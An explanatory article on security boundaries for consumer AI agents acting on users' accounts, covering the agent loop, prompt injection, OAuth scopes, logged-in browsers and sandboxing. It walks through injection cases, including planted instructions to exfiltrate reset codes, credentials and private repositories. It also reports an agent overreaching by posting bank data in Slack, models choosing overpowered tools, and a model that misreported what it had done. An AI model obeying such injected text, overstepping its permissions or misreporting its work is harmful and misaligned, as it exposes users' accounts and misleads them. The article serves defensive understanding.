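# Permission control and security boundaries in consumer AI agents that act on users' accounts

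## What consumer agents do with accounts, and what can go wrong

A consumer AI agent is a product in which a language model plans and carries out actions on a private person's files, email, websites and accounts. Bhatia (2026) explains in *I've been using an AI agent for a month* that a chatbot drafts an email, while an agent finds the relevant information, writes the email and sends it. To do this, the agent needs access to the user's mailbox and permission to send from it. Much of the usefulness and much of the risk of these products come from that access.

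Most of the tasks are routine. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a $300 price cut on a TV the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The journalist Casey Newton tried the same kind of agent on real work. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of Newton's report, it declined a radio invitation that clashed with Newton's schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and helped fill in an insurance broker's document. For that document, it found the lease, searched city websites and checked budget files, so the same model handled both private files and text from the open web.

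### The main products

OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers and connect to their accounts, appeared in late 2025 under another name. In September 2026, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) described it as popular with developers but not yet widespread. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which works on files and folders the user gives it access to, came out in January 2026.

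OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent earlier, on 17 July 2025 (MacRumors, 2025). It was available only with paid plans, and ordinary subscribers got 40 requests a month. The product no longer exists. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks across connected apps and files that OpenAI introduced on 9 July 2026. The old page is still worth reading because it explains the risks plainly.

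Consumer agents reached the mass market that autumn. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, on phones, on the web and inside WhatsApp, according to Wheatley (2026), *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse*. Muse has a browser, a file system and a terminal for running commands. It is free for most people, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Later in September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, heavily promoted Muse as a new peer to Instagram and WhatsApp, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*.

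OpenAI responded with dots on 29 September, according to the date on *Introducing dots*. At first, only subscribers paying $100 a month could use them. OpenAI opened dots to the $20 plan and to Europe on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

Instinct, an agent from a startup of the same name, was still in stealth and invitation-only on 21 August, according to ClawBeat's *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing* (2026). It has no app. The agent has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer, and users text it, call it or forward it their mail. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026) that it operates websites, reads the verification codes that services send at login and pays with the user's bank card. The number of users is uncertain. Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026)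 puts it above 100,000 within weeks of launch, and 虎嗅网 reported an unsustainable growth rate of 10 to 11 percent a day, which doubles the total about once a week.

### The agent loop

A user might ask an agent to find the plumber's invoice in their mailbox and pay it. The same mailbox might hold an email from a stranger containing an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address.

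What happens next depends on two components that are easy to lump together. One is the language model, which only produces text. The other is an ordinary program around it, which turns some of that text into actions. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe the arrangement as a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop. For the invoice, the loop runs roughly like this:

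1. The program puts together a text from the vendor's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request, and passes it to the model.
2. The model forms a plan (search the mail, open the invoice, pay it) and writes a tool call, which is one request to do something outside itself. Here it asks for a mailbox search for the word "invoice".
3. The program reads the call and, if nothing stops it, runs it through a connector, the link between the agent and an outside service such as Gmail.
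4. The mail service returns the matching messages. The program adds them to the text and hands the longer text back to the model.
5. The model writes the next call, perhaps to open an attachment, and after that a call to pay $240 to the account number on the invoice. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer in place of a call.

The model handles steps 2 and 5, and conventional software handles the rest. A model cannot move money or send a message by itself. It can only produce a request, which has no effect on an account until a program runs it. That program can refuse the request, and so can the mail service or bank that receives it. For example, when ChatGPT shows an approval card with the name of the app and the proposed action, the user can press "Deny" to prevent the action from running.

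Security engineers call the component that permits or rejects each action a reference monitor. It applies a policy that states which actions are allowed, on which data and under which conditions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and several other institutions, bases its argument on this component. It proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats any program that somebody might have tampered with, enforcing limits from outside without assuming that the model will behave well. On this view, a forbidden action that the software blocks in time is not a security violation, whatever the model was trying to do.

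A permission check only works if every call passes through it and it can determine what the call means. A connector call specifies its action, such as sending a particular message to a particular address. Browser agents are harder to check because they operate websites through clicks and keystrokes, and a click at a given spot on the screen looks the same to the surrounding program whether the button reads "next page" or "pay now". Christodorescu and colleagues warn that rules at the level of clicks are brittle, while rules at a higher level may have nothing concrete to apply to.

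The position paper concedes the further limit that a reference monitor enforces only the policy it has, which may not capture what the user meant by "pay the plumber". Making the policy match the user's intent is an open research problem.

### Prompt injection

In step 4, the stranger's email enters the text that the model works from, a few lines away from the user's own request. If the model writes a call that forwards the bank statements, the attack has succeeded. This attack is called prompt injection. The attacker plants text in something the agent reads and words it so that the model will follow it as an instruction. The stranger needed only the user's email address, not a password or malware.

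OpenAI gives a similar example on the help page for ChatGPT agent. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check their calendar and recent emails. While researching restaurants, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's website. The attacker may be able to use the code to take over the account it belongs to.

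The weakness arises because a language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes what should come next from the whole sequence. That sequence includes the vendor's rules, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the stranger's email. The program can put markers around the email to show that it is only data, but the markers are also tokens, and nothing in the model's design forces it to treat the email as data.

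Other fields of computing solved this problem long ago by keeping instructions and data apart. Processors can mark a region of memory as data, which prevents anything stored there from running as a program. Databases have "prepared statements", in which the programmer fixes the command first and the database inserts the customer's text afterwards, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the database treats it as a name. Language models have no equivalent, and according to the position paper, persistent attackers have consistently got around attempts to mark explicitly which text is instructions and which is data.

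Vendors can train a model to put the user's words above text from a document, but this only makes it more likely that the model will do so. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a check that correctly denies unauthorised access 99 percent of the time, and point out that attackers can exploit the remaining 1 percent. At that rate, if each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 malicious emails gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Attackers who can test wordings beforehand can send one that has already worked instead of relying on chance.

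An agent would stop working if its model ignored every instruction that did not come from the user. The plumber's invoice contains instructions to pay a given amount to a given account by a given date and to quote a reference, and the user wants the agent to follow them. Tool documentation also has to influence the model, or the model could not use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an entry in a software project's issue tracker. The agent finds that the entry depends on another one and decides to summarise both. Nobody told it to do this, but most users would be pleased. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text that prompted the change in the task came from and how far the change goes. A model cannot easily judge either of these from a stream of tokens.

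People disagree about how pessimistic to be about this. The position paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that depend on the model to separate instructions from data. This conjecture is based on a long run of broken defences and has not been proved. The paper does not dismiss training, since a model that resists most attacks leaves less for the other controls to catch, but it argues that security must not rest on the model alone. The invoice example supports this, because handling that mailbox correctly requires the model to act on one email and disregard the next.

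### Four sources of harm

Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, would like an agent to take over some administrative chores but does not trust commercial agents with email or banking details. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, Kovetz explains that somebody could take advantage of the agent, or the agent could go beyond the user's instructions. Harm can also come from third-party tools and from the company that runs the agent.

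An outside attacker controls some of what the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a message, but has no other access. The damage can outlast the task. In one attack that the position paper analyses, instructions from an untrusted document or website were saved in ChatGPT's memory feature, and the Mac app then kept sending the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

A malicious third-party tool is better placed to do harm because the user has already given it access. Agents gain new abilities from add-ons, such as those on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, and from tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for presenting tools to models. Each tool's description enters the model's text in step 1, before the agent opens any email. The description of an add-on that reads PDF invoices, for example, could include an instruction to pass along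 every attachment in the mailbox "for better accuracy". The add-on could also keep a copy of whatever the agent gives it during normal use. Web browsers face a comparable problem with scripts from other sites, which they contain by checking the address each script comes from and restricting what it can do. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, agents lack both safeguards, because the origin of an instruction is hard to establish and the available ways of restricting its effects are at best probabilistic.

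Overreach is an action beyond what the user authorised, taken without any attacker's involvement. An agent might find two unpaid invoices from a plumber and pay both, although the user was disputing the older one. Or it might be unable to open an attachment and write to the plumber for a new copy, mentioning the user's travel dates from the calendar. Vague requests make overreach more likely, and OpenAI's help page advises against prompts like "check my email and handle everything". Overreach is also hard to notice when the user learns of it only from the agent's own report. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that OpenAI scrapped one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots launched the next day on an earlier model.

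Agent security engineering does least to address harm from the vendor. An agent that handles a user's mail must read it, and in a cloud product the mail then passes through the vendor's computers. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, an analysis of ChatGPT agent, warns that such tools will generate new sets of data about people, share data on a new scale and store it beyond the user's reach, where governments may request it. It also objects that OpenAI had enabled training on personal customers' data by default. OpenAI's help page for the product stated that a limited number of authorised staff and outside service providers could view a user's content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user had opted out, improve the models.

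Meta (2026) promises that Muse does not share conversations or stored data with its advertising systems, and lets users opt out of training. It also announced a later version encrypted with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that the version people signed up for in September does not prevent Meta from accessing their data.

Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse with a cut of transactions, and Instinct has similar plans. Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, argues that an agent funded by advertising would manipulate its users, whereas commissions align the company's interests with theirs. This argument is only partly convincing, because a company that earns on each purchase has a reason to encourage purchases and perhaps to favor some sellers. These reports contain no evidence that either company steers its agent this way.

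A check on tool calls can in principle stop the first three kinds of harm without identifying the cause, because a transfer of bank statements to an unknown address looks the same whether an email, an add-on or a model error triggered it. The check offers little protection against the vendor, which usually wrote it and runs it.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the rights its current task needs. It dates from the 1970s, and phones apply a version of it when they make an app ask for access to the camera. An app's developer can list its permissions in advance because the app does much the same thing every day. An agent's task changes with each request, so the permissions needed to "pay the plumber's invoice" can't be determined until the user submits that request. A person or program then has to work them out from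 its plain-English wording.

Christodorescu and colleagues apply this to a small task, commenting on entry 745 of an issue tracker. The agent should be able to open that entry and write in its comment box, but should have no access to anything else on the site or in the user's browser session, the logged-in state that normally carries all the user's rights there. If the user then asks for a summary of the same entry, the agent's rights should change. By then, however, the model's text contains material from the page, which an attacker may have written, so any system that derives the new rights from that text may let the attacker influence them. Clearing the text and starting again is safe but discards what the agent has learned.

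Rights can be narrow in some respects and wide open in others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels, and the plumber's invoice shows why all of them count:

- the tools the agent can see: mail search and payment, but no tool for sending mail;
- the single call: whether a payment makes sense at this step, before the agent has opened any invoice;
- the contents of the call: this payee and this amount, rather than payments in general;
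- the data that comes back: the invoice, without the bank statements in the next folder;
- delegation: a helper agent that reads the PDF should not inherit the power to pay.

Consumer products offer some control over permissions. Muse users, for instance, can choose whether the agent may only read their mail or also send it. That setting applies at the level of tools and stays in place from one task to the next. If a user lets the agent send mail on Monday to answer a dinner invitation, the agent can still send mail on Tuesday, and a malicious email from a stranger could exploit that permission. Vendors and developers also have a reason to grant broad permissions, because flexibility helps sell an agent and each missing permission means a task it cannot finish or another question to the user.

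Reviewing permissions one at a time misses part of the danger. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that each permission in a chain may look harmless even when the combination does not. For example, reading mail and sending mail each seem harmless, but an agent that can do both can send the contents of a mailbox to anyone.

Computer scientists would call this agent a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its rights on their behalf. Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 for a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, even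 though the user did not.

An agent with access to a user's mailbox is the same kind of deputy. A stranger cannot read the user's bank statements, but the agent can, and the stranger can send text that the agent will read. If the agent follows instructions in that text, the resulting call looks legitimate to the mail service because it comes from the user's own agent with the user's permission. Detecting the problem requires knowing on whose behalf the agent made the call, and the call does not include that information unless someone has built a system to track it.

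Least privilege limits how much a confused deputy can give away. If the agent has no right to send mail during this task, it cannot forward the statements by email, even if a stranger persuades it to try. But least privilege does not block an attack that uses only the rights the task needs. A stranger could email a fake copy of the plumber's invoice, with the same logo and $240 due but a different account number, and the agent could pay it using the same rights it needs to read and pay the real one.

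## How an agent gets into an account: tokens, passwords and logged-in browsers

How much a deceived agent can do with an account depends largely on how it got in. A connector usually holds an OAuth token, a credential that the service issues for a specific set of actions. That set can be narrow, but in practice it often isn't. On sites without a connector, a password manager can fill in the user's login for the agent, or the agent can work in a browser where the user has already logged in. Either way, the agent can do nearly everything the user can do on that site.

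### Consent screens and tokens

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an app some access to an account without giving it the password. When a user connects Gmail to an agent, the exchange runs like this:

1. The agent's vendor, which has registered with Google beforehand, sends the user's browser to a page on Google's own site. The request contains the vendor's identifier and a list of scopes, which are named bundles of rights such as "read mail".
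2. The user logs in to Google there, so the vendor never handles the password. Google shows a consent screen with the name of the app and the scopes, and the user accepts or refuses.
3. Google sends the browser back to the vendor with a one-time code. The vendor's server exchanges the code for an access token and, usually, a refresh token.
4. From then on, the connector attaches the access token to each tool call. Google's servers look up its scopes and reject any request that falls outside them.

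The check in step 4 is ordinary code that runs on Google's servers. A malicious email can change the model's requests, but it cannot add a scope to the token.

A Google access token lasts about an hour, but the vendor can use a refresh token to get a new one without involving the user. The refresh token normally has no fixed end date. It stops working if the user revokes it, if the vendor leaves it unused for six months or, where it covers Gmail, if the user changes their password. The access token's short life limits the damage if somebody steals it, but it doesn't restrain an agent that has too many rights, because the agent can keep getting new tokens.

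Users can revoke the grant by removing the app in their Google account settings. This stops future requests but does not take back anything the agent has already read. Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, that a cached result can outlast the permission that produced it, and that a helper agent may carry on after the main agent has changed its plan. If someone disconnects Gmail on Friday, the agent may therefore still have bank statements it read on Tuesday in its files or memory.

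### How coarse the scopes are

Google offers several scopes for Gmail. The main ones are:

| Scope | What the app may do |
|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, such as sender and subject, but not the text of messages |
| gmail.readonly | Read every message, and see the mailbox settings |
| gmail.send | Send mail as the user, without reading any |
| gmail.modify | Read, send, label, archive and bin messages, but not delete them permanently |
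| Full access | All of the above, and permanent deletion |

An agent needs to read only one email to pay the plumber, but the narrowest of these scopes that shows an email's text covers the whole mailbox, including bank statements and any password reset codes. None of the scopes restricts an app to one sender or folder, and gmail.send does not limit who the app can write to. Some scopes also combine rights that a user might want to keep separate. For example, an agent that archives newsletters needs gmail.modify, which also lets it send mail.

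A token can give an agent far more access than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) considers a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol. The user generates a string called a "classic" personal access token on GitHub, with a scope called "repo", and gives it to the assistant. The assistant then has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them on every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

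Attackers can exploit the difference. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and one restricted to reading the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and a later one might involve another repository. A user who chooses a narrow token has to keep replacing it, so a broad one is tempting.

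Software often had more permissions than it needed long before consumer agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had excess permissions, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1 percent of theirs. Most of those programs did the same thing on every run, so the extra permissions went unused. An agent chooses its own actions, so it may well use them. In a test with 544 scenarios, six of 11 models picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 percent of cases.

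Some research systems try to compute the smallest set of scopes for each task. Parkinson and colleagues instead propose credentials that expand and shrink as the agent works. The agent starts with a small set of rights and can request more, up to a limit its owner sets. A separate program, which treats the model as untrusted, issues a short-lived credential for each extra right and withdraws it when the time runs out. Each extra right also uses up part of a budget that refills over time, and the model can see how much it would use before choosing an action.

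The price depends on the power of the operation, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. It is then multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination of rights already present in the session. Suppose the rules forbid an agent to combine untrusted text, private data and a channel to the outside. If the session has one of the three, the multiplier is 1.5. If it has two, the multiplier is 3, and the program refuses any request for the third at any price. Giving up a right does not lower the multiplier, because whatever the agent has read is still in its context.

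This would have stopped the GitHub attack, but it works badly for email. A mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers, so under that rule an agent that had read the user's mail could not send a reply in the same session. Replying is a large part of what people want these agents to do. The paper presents a concept and leaves open how well it would work in practice.

### Passwords the model never sees

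Many sites people want an agent to use, such as a local utility company's, offer no connector, so the agent has to log in the way a person does. The crudest method is for the user to paste the password into the chat, where it becomes part of the model's input. A malicious page can then include instructions for the model to repeat the password, and a copy may stay in the conversation history.

OpenAI's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers and carries out web tasks for the user, could not log in to any website when it launched. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August 2026, and that its documentation had ruled out accepting credentials or using password managers until shortly before then. ChatGPT dots gained the ability to sign in on 2 December. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites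 for you* (2026), citing OpenAI's release notes, reports that a dot can use logins from ChatGPT Password Manager, a connected 1Password vault or the password manager on the user's phone. OpenAI has not published a list of the websites it supports.

1Password (2026) says that in its version, an agent that reaches a login page uses its own digital key to prove its identity to 1Password. The user sees on their own device which login the agent is requesting and why. If the user approves, 1Password enters the password directly into the form without sending it to the agent. The company announced the system in October 2026, with Muse, dots and several other agents among its partners.

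A user can also type the password into a form that ChatGPT displays. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the form passes the username and password directly to the remote browser, that the model cannot see them and that ChatGPT does not store them. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the address and the live page. These checks matter because the form could still send the password to a fake site, even though the model cannot see it.

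Keeping passwords from the model improves security because a malicious page cannot get the model to reveal a password it never received, and the agent cannot try that password elsewhere. But the protection covers only passwords entered through the official routes. Xcelcor notes that OpenAI excludes passwords that users paste into the chat or leave in a document.

Once a website accepts the password, it gives the browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser sends with every later request in place of the password. Notebookcheck points out that the cookie is enough to get into the account without the password or the second factor. The cookie is stored in a browser on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI says the login persists for future tasks until it expires.

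OpenAI gives the example of an agent that signs in to a utility account and compares plans. The user might approve that login on Monday. On Thursday, while working on something else, the agent might read a malicious email telling it to switch the user to an expensive plan. The agent would not need the password again, so 1Password would have nothing to approve. OpenAI designs its agent to ask before making such commitments, and Xcelcor reports that users must carry out the most sensitive actions themselves, such as transferring money. But these are OpenAI's restrictions on its own agent, and the utility company's website would treat the request as the customer's.

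Aashish Tripathi, 1Password's chief product officer, said in the company's announcement that an agent should be able to do its job "without getting permanent access to everything behind the account". Filling in the password does not achieve this, because it only lets the user control whether the agent gets in. The website determines what the agent can do there and for how long, and most websites designed their sessions for a customer entitled to everything in the account.

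Users can sign the agent out by clearing the cloud browser's cookies, for one site or for all of them. This deletes only the browser's copy, so if somebody has stolen another copy, the user needs to end the session on the website itself. Many sites have a "sign out of all devices" button for this.

### Browsers that are already logged in

The quickest way to give an agent access to an account is to let it use the browser where the user is already logged in, because nobody has to approve a new login. OpenAI says its Chrome extension is for tasks that need the user's existing profile, with its cookies, open tabs and signed-in sessions. OpenAI's cloud browser, by contrast, keeps its own cookies and cannot use the logins on the user's computer.

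An agent working in the user's browser has all of the user's rights on each site where the user is logged in. The session cookie identifies the user, and the website's servers apply the user's rights to every request that comes with it, with no separate list of rights for the agent. If an agent reads Gmail through a token limited to gmail.readonly, Google rejects any attempt to send a message. The same agent working in a browser with Gmail open can send mail, empty the mailbox or set up a rule that forwards everything to a stranger, because its clicks produce the same requests as the user's.

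Users can still keep a list of the websites ChatGPT may use in Chrome, which lets them exclude their bank but not limit ChatGPT to part of their mailbox. Some websites require the password again before a sensitive change, such as a new email address. A separate browser profile that is logged in only to the sites the agent needs also limits its access, but it is less convenient than the user's usual profile.

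A newer arrangement lets websites offer the agent named functions, such as one that updates a shopping cart. OpenAI calls these site tools. Like connector calls, they are easier to check than clicks, but they work through the user's signed-in session, so a tool can do anything the site builds it to do. OpenAI warns that site tools may expose functions that the page does not offer, and lists data theft and prompt injection among the risks.

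### Several agents, one set of logins

People who use several agents often think of them as separate assistants. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, encourages this. Its announcement of Grok Bot, quoted in *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026), describes employees who run several bots at once, with a "chief of staff" in charge of specialists for the inbox, expenses or recruiting.

In October 2026, *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) quoted Shane Mac, a chief executive and technology investor, describing how one of his agents had posted his personal bank balances in his company's Slack chat, where his colleagues could see them. The post also showed what he had been spending money on. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that this happened after Mac's agents shared one cloud computer.

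A finance agent needs to see the bank account, and an agent that handles office messages needs to post in Slack. If both run on the same computer, each can use the cookies, files and connections that the user set up for the other unless something keeps them separate, so both agents can reach the bank account and Slack. The job description in an agent's prompt does not prevent this, because it influences what the model tries to do but does not restrict which stored logins it can use.

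The remedy is to attach logins and tokens to each agent instead of sharing them across all of the user's agents. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes each dot as having its own machine. That separation helps somewhat, but it would have little effect if every agent could still call the same connectors. Information could also leak through memory. Xcelcor reports that a dot and ChatGPT share memories, and that users cannot view or delete individual dot memories. Something one assistant learns from a bank statement could therefore turn up in another conversation, even if only the first assistant can open the bank's website.

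### An identity for the agent

An agent can act with rights the user delegates to it, or it can have its own account with its own rights. Industry guidance cited by Parkinson and colleagues recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a specific scope. A user can do a simple version of this at home by creating a new Google account for the agent and sharing one folder with it. The agent cannot open the user's other files, the version history shows which edits it made, and the user can stop sharing the folder without changing their own login. Instinct's agent has its own email address and phone number, and it works partly this way when users forward it selected messages.

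Recognising an agent is harder on websites where it has to use the customer's account. Google can at least identify which app is making a request from its OAuth token, but a session cookie doesn't identify the app, so the site needs another way to recognise the agent.

OpenAI's cloud browser uses a system called Web Bot Auth to identify itself to websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the browser adds a cryptographic signature to each request and a header that names ChatGPT as the source. OpenAI publishes the public keys, which anyone can use to check the signatures but not to forge them. Companies that filter traffic for websites, such as Cloudflare and Akamai, check the signatures automatically. A shop could use the signatures to recognize ChatGPT and let it fill a basket, but require the customer to confirm any new delivery address.

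The signature proves only that the request came from ChatGPT's browser. It does not show what the user asked for. If a malicious web page causes the agent to make a request, that request has an equally valid signature.

Researchers have proposed ways to include the missing information. Zhou and Zhang describe protocols that link a user, an agent and a set of scopes, so that a service can see on whose behalf the agent is acting. Other designs tie a signed credential to a specific call, or use tokens whose rights an agent can reduce but not expand before passing them to a helper. In a system called SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of one operation. For the plumber, this might be a payment of $240 to a particular account. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description. The agent would have no password or session afterwards.

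These designs address the confused deputy problem more directly than a narrower scope does, because the service can check whose authority is behind a request. But they require the bank or shop to accept the new credentials and define its operations precisely enough for a user to approve them one at a time. The custodian will still send money to the account number on a fake invoice if the user approves the payment.

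### When the website objects

A website that can recognise an agent can block it. OpenAI tells users that each website ultimately decides whether to allow the cloud browser. The legal question is whether a site may block an agent that the account holder has given permission to use the account.

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the leading test. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in a federal court in California in November 2025, relying partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which prohibits access to a computer "without authorization". It alleged that Perplexity had ignored its demands to stop and had disguised the agent's activity as ordinary Chrome browsing. Perplexity replied that the agent works for the user and should have the same permissions, and accused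 Amazon of wanting to keep people looking at advertisements.

Amazon could point to an earlier case involving Power Ventures, which ran a site that collected people's social media accounts in one place and entered their Facebook accounts with their permission. Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided that continuing after that point was unauthorised access. The court compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can ban him from the building, and having the key does not entitle him to come back.

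In March 2026 the judge in the Amazon case, Maxine Chesney, took a similar view and granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet had entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold later that month. Chesney's ruling did not settle the question, because a preliminary injunction rests on a judge's estimate of who will probably win.

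There are good arguments both for and against requiring a shop's consent, as well as the customer's, before an agent can buy from it. Customers may use any browser they like, and many would see little difference between clicking "buy" themselves and having software do it. If the shop's consent is necessary, a large platform can exclude rival agents and admit only its own. On the other hand, the shop has to deal with disputed orders and stolen accounts, and it cannot judge a suspicious purchase properly if an agent passes itself off as the customer. The shop can also learn little from the customer's permission about an order that the agent placed after reading a malicious review.

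The dispute gives vendors a reason not to identify their agents. Websites can apply narrower rules to an agent that identifies itself, but they can also block it easily. An agent that looks like an ordinary browser may get into more sites and seem more capable to customers, though a court could order the vendor to stop.

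## Where the agent runs, and what isolation contains

The login an agent uses determines what it can do on a website. The machine it runs on determines what else it can reach, such as the user's documents and the logins stored on the same disk. An agent can run directly on the user's computer with all the user's rights. It can run there in a sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. Or it can run in the vendor's cloud on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Before the user adds any connectors, its reach is roughly as follows:

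| Placement | Files | Network | Stored logins | Memory from earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on the user's computer (early OpenClaw) | Everything the user can open | Any address | Whatever the user's account can read, often including key files | Notes and logs on the user's disk |
| Local sandbox (Claude Cowork) | Folders the user selects, plus Claude's own settings folder | Approved addresses | None, because they stay in the computer's keychain | Notes saved in those folders |
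| Cloud virtual machine (Muse) | Files on the cloud machine | Addresses that a separate check allows | None directly, because the agent never sees the real credentials | Memory files and logs on the cloud machine |

### Directly on the user's computer

What a program may do on a computer depends largely on which user started it. An early OpenClaw installation normally ran under the user's own account, so it could open the user's tax returns as well as the plumber's invoice. This arrangement takes no setup, and the agent can find a file wherever it is. But a mistake can affect anything on the computer. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, an essay on agent security, cites a report that one of Google's agents accidentally wiped a user's entire disk.

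Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 internal exercise that simulated an attack through Claude Code, its coding agent. A researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine setup steps, but one step told Claude to read the file with the colleague's cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The colleague ran the prompt, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Training a model to put the user's words first does not help here, since the user supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, by keeping the file out of reach or blocking the outgoing request.

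The essay proposes treating the agent as a second user of the device. Families already share computers this way, with a separate account for each person and files that the others cannot open. The agent would get its own account and home folder, no administrator rights and a short list of commands it may run. Its network traffic would pass through a program that allows only listed destinations, and it would have a fixed share of the processor and memory. The user could share only a folder of household bills with it. Linux and similar systems already have all the necessary mechanisms.

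During setup, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, creates dedicated Windows accounts and runs its commands under them, with firewall rules to control network access, according to InfoQ (2026).

A second account protects files better than it protects what is on the screen. If the agent operates the user's own desktop, it can see private messages and notifications and press any button the user can press. The essay therefore proposes that apps offer agents a separate interface. A mail app could then let the agent draft a message without giving it any way to send one. App makers would have to build these interfaces, and the essay argues that they would benefit from being able to tell agents and people apart. Until they do, an agent with its own account on the laptop may still use the user's Gmail account.

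### In a sandbox on the same computer

Codex runs commands in an ordinary sandbox. The operating system starts each command with reduced rights, and OpenAI says that every program the command starts inherits the same limits. If the agent writes a script that launches a second program, that program has no more access than the script.

By default, Codex can change files only in the project folder and its commands have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Some folders inside the project stay read-only, including the one for Codex's own settings, so the agent can't loosen its restrictions there. Codex asks the user when a task requires more access. A user can turn off both these limits and the approval requests with an option whose name begins with "dangerously-bypass" (short form "yolo").

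Turning off the network suits a programmer editing code, but an agent that answers email needs network access. Its user may also be unable to tell whether a command is dangerous, which is the reason Anthropic gives for putting Claude Cowork behind a stronger boundary than Claude Code. Claude Code's sandbox relies on the computer's own kernel, the core of the operating system, so a serious kernel bug could let the agent escape. Cowork uses a virtual machine with a separate kernel, so an attacker would have to defeat the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Virtual machines are slower, and Anthropic rates their overhead as high and that of its lightweight sandbox as very low.

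In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. It could see the folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder, but nothing else on the computer. The user's credentials stayed outside, in the computer's keychain. The virtual machine got only a limited token for that session, which could be revoked without affecting the user's own login. Folders can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option suits tasks like sorting receipts, where an agent has to rename and move files but a mistaken deletion would be harmful.

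Anthropic later moved part of the agent out of the virtual machine because, if the machine failed to start, Cowork became unusable and Claude could not help fix the problem. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that the agent loop now runs directly on the computer, along with file reading and writing, web fetches and local add-ons. Only shell commands and code that Claude writes run in the virtual machine. Ordinary checks in the Cowork app restrict the rest to the connected folders and permitted addresses.

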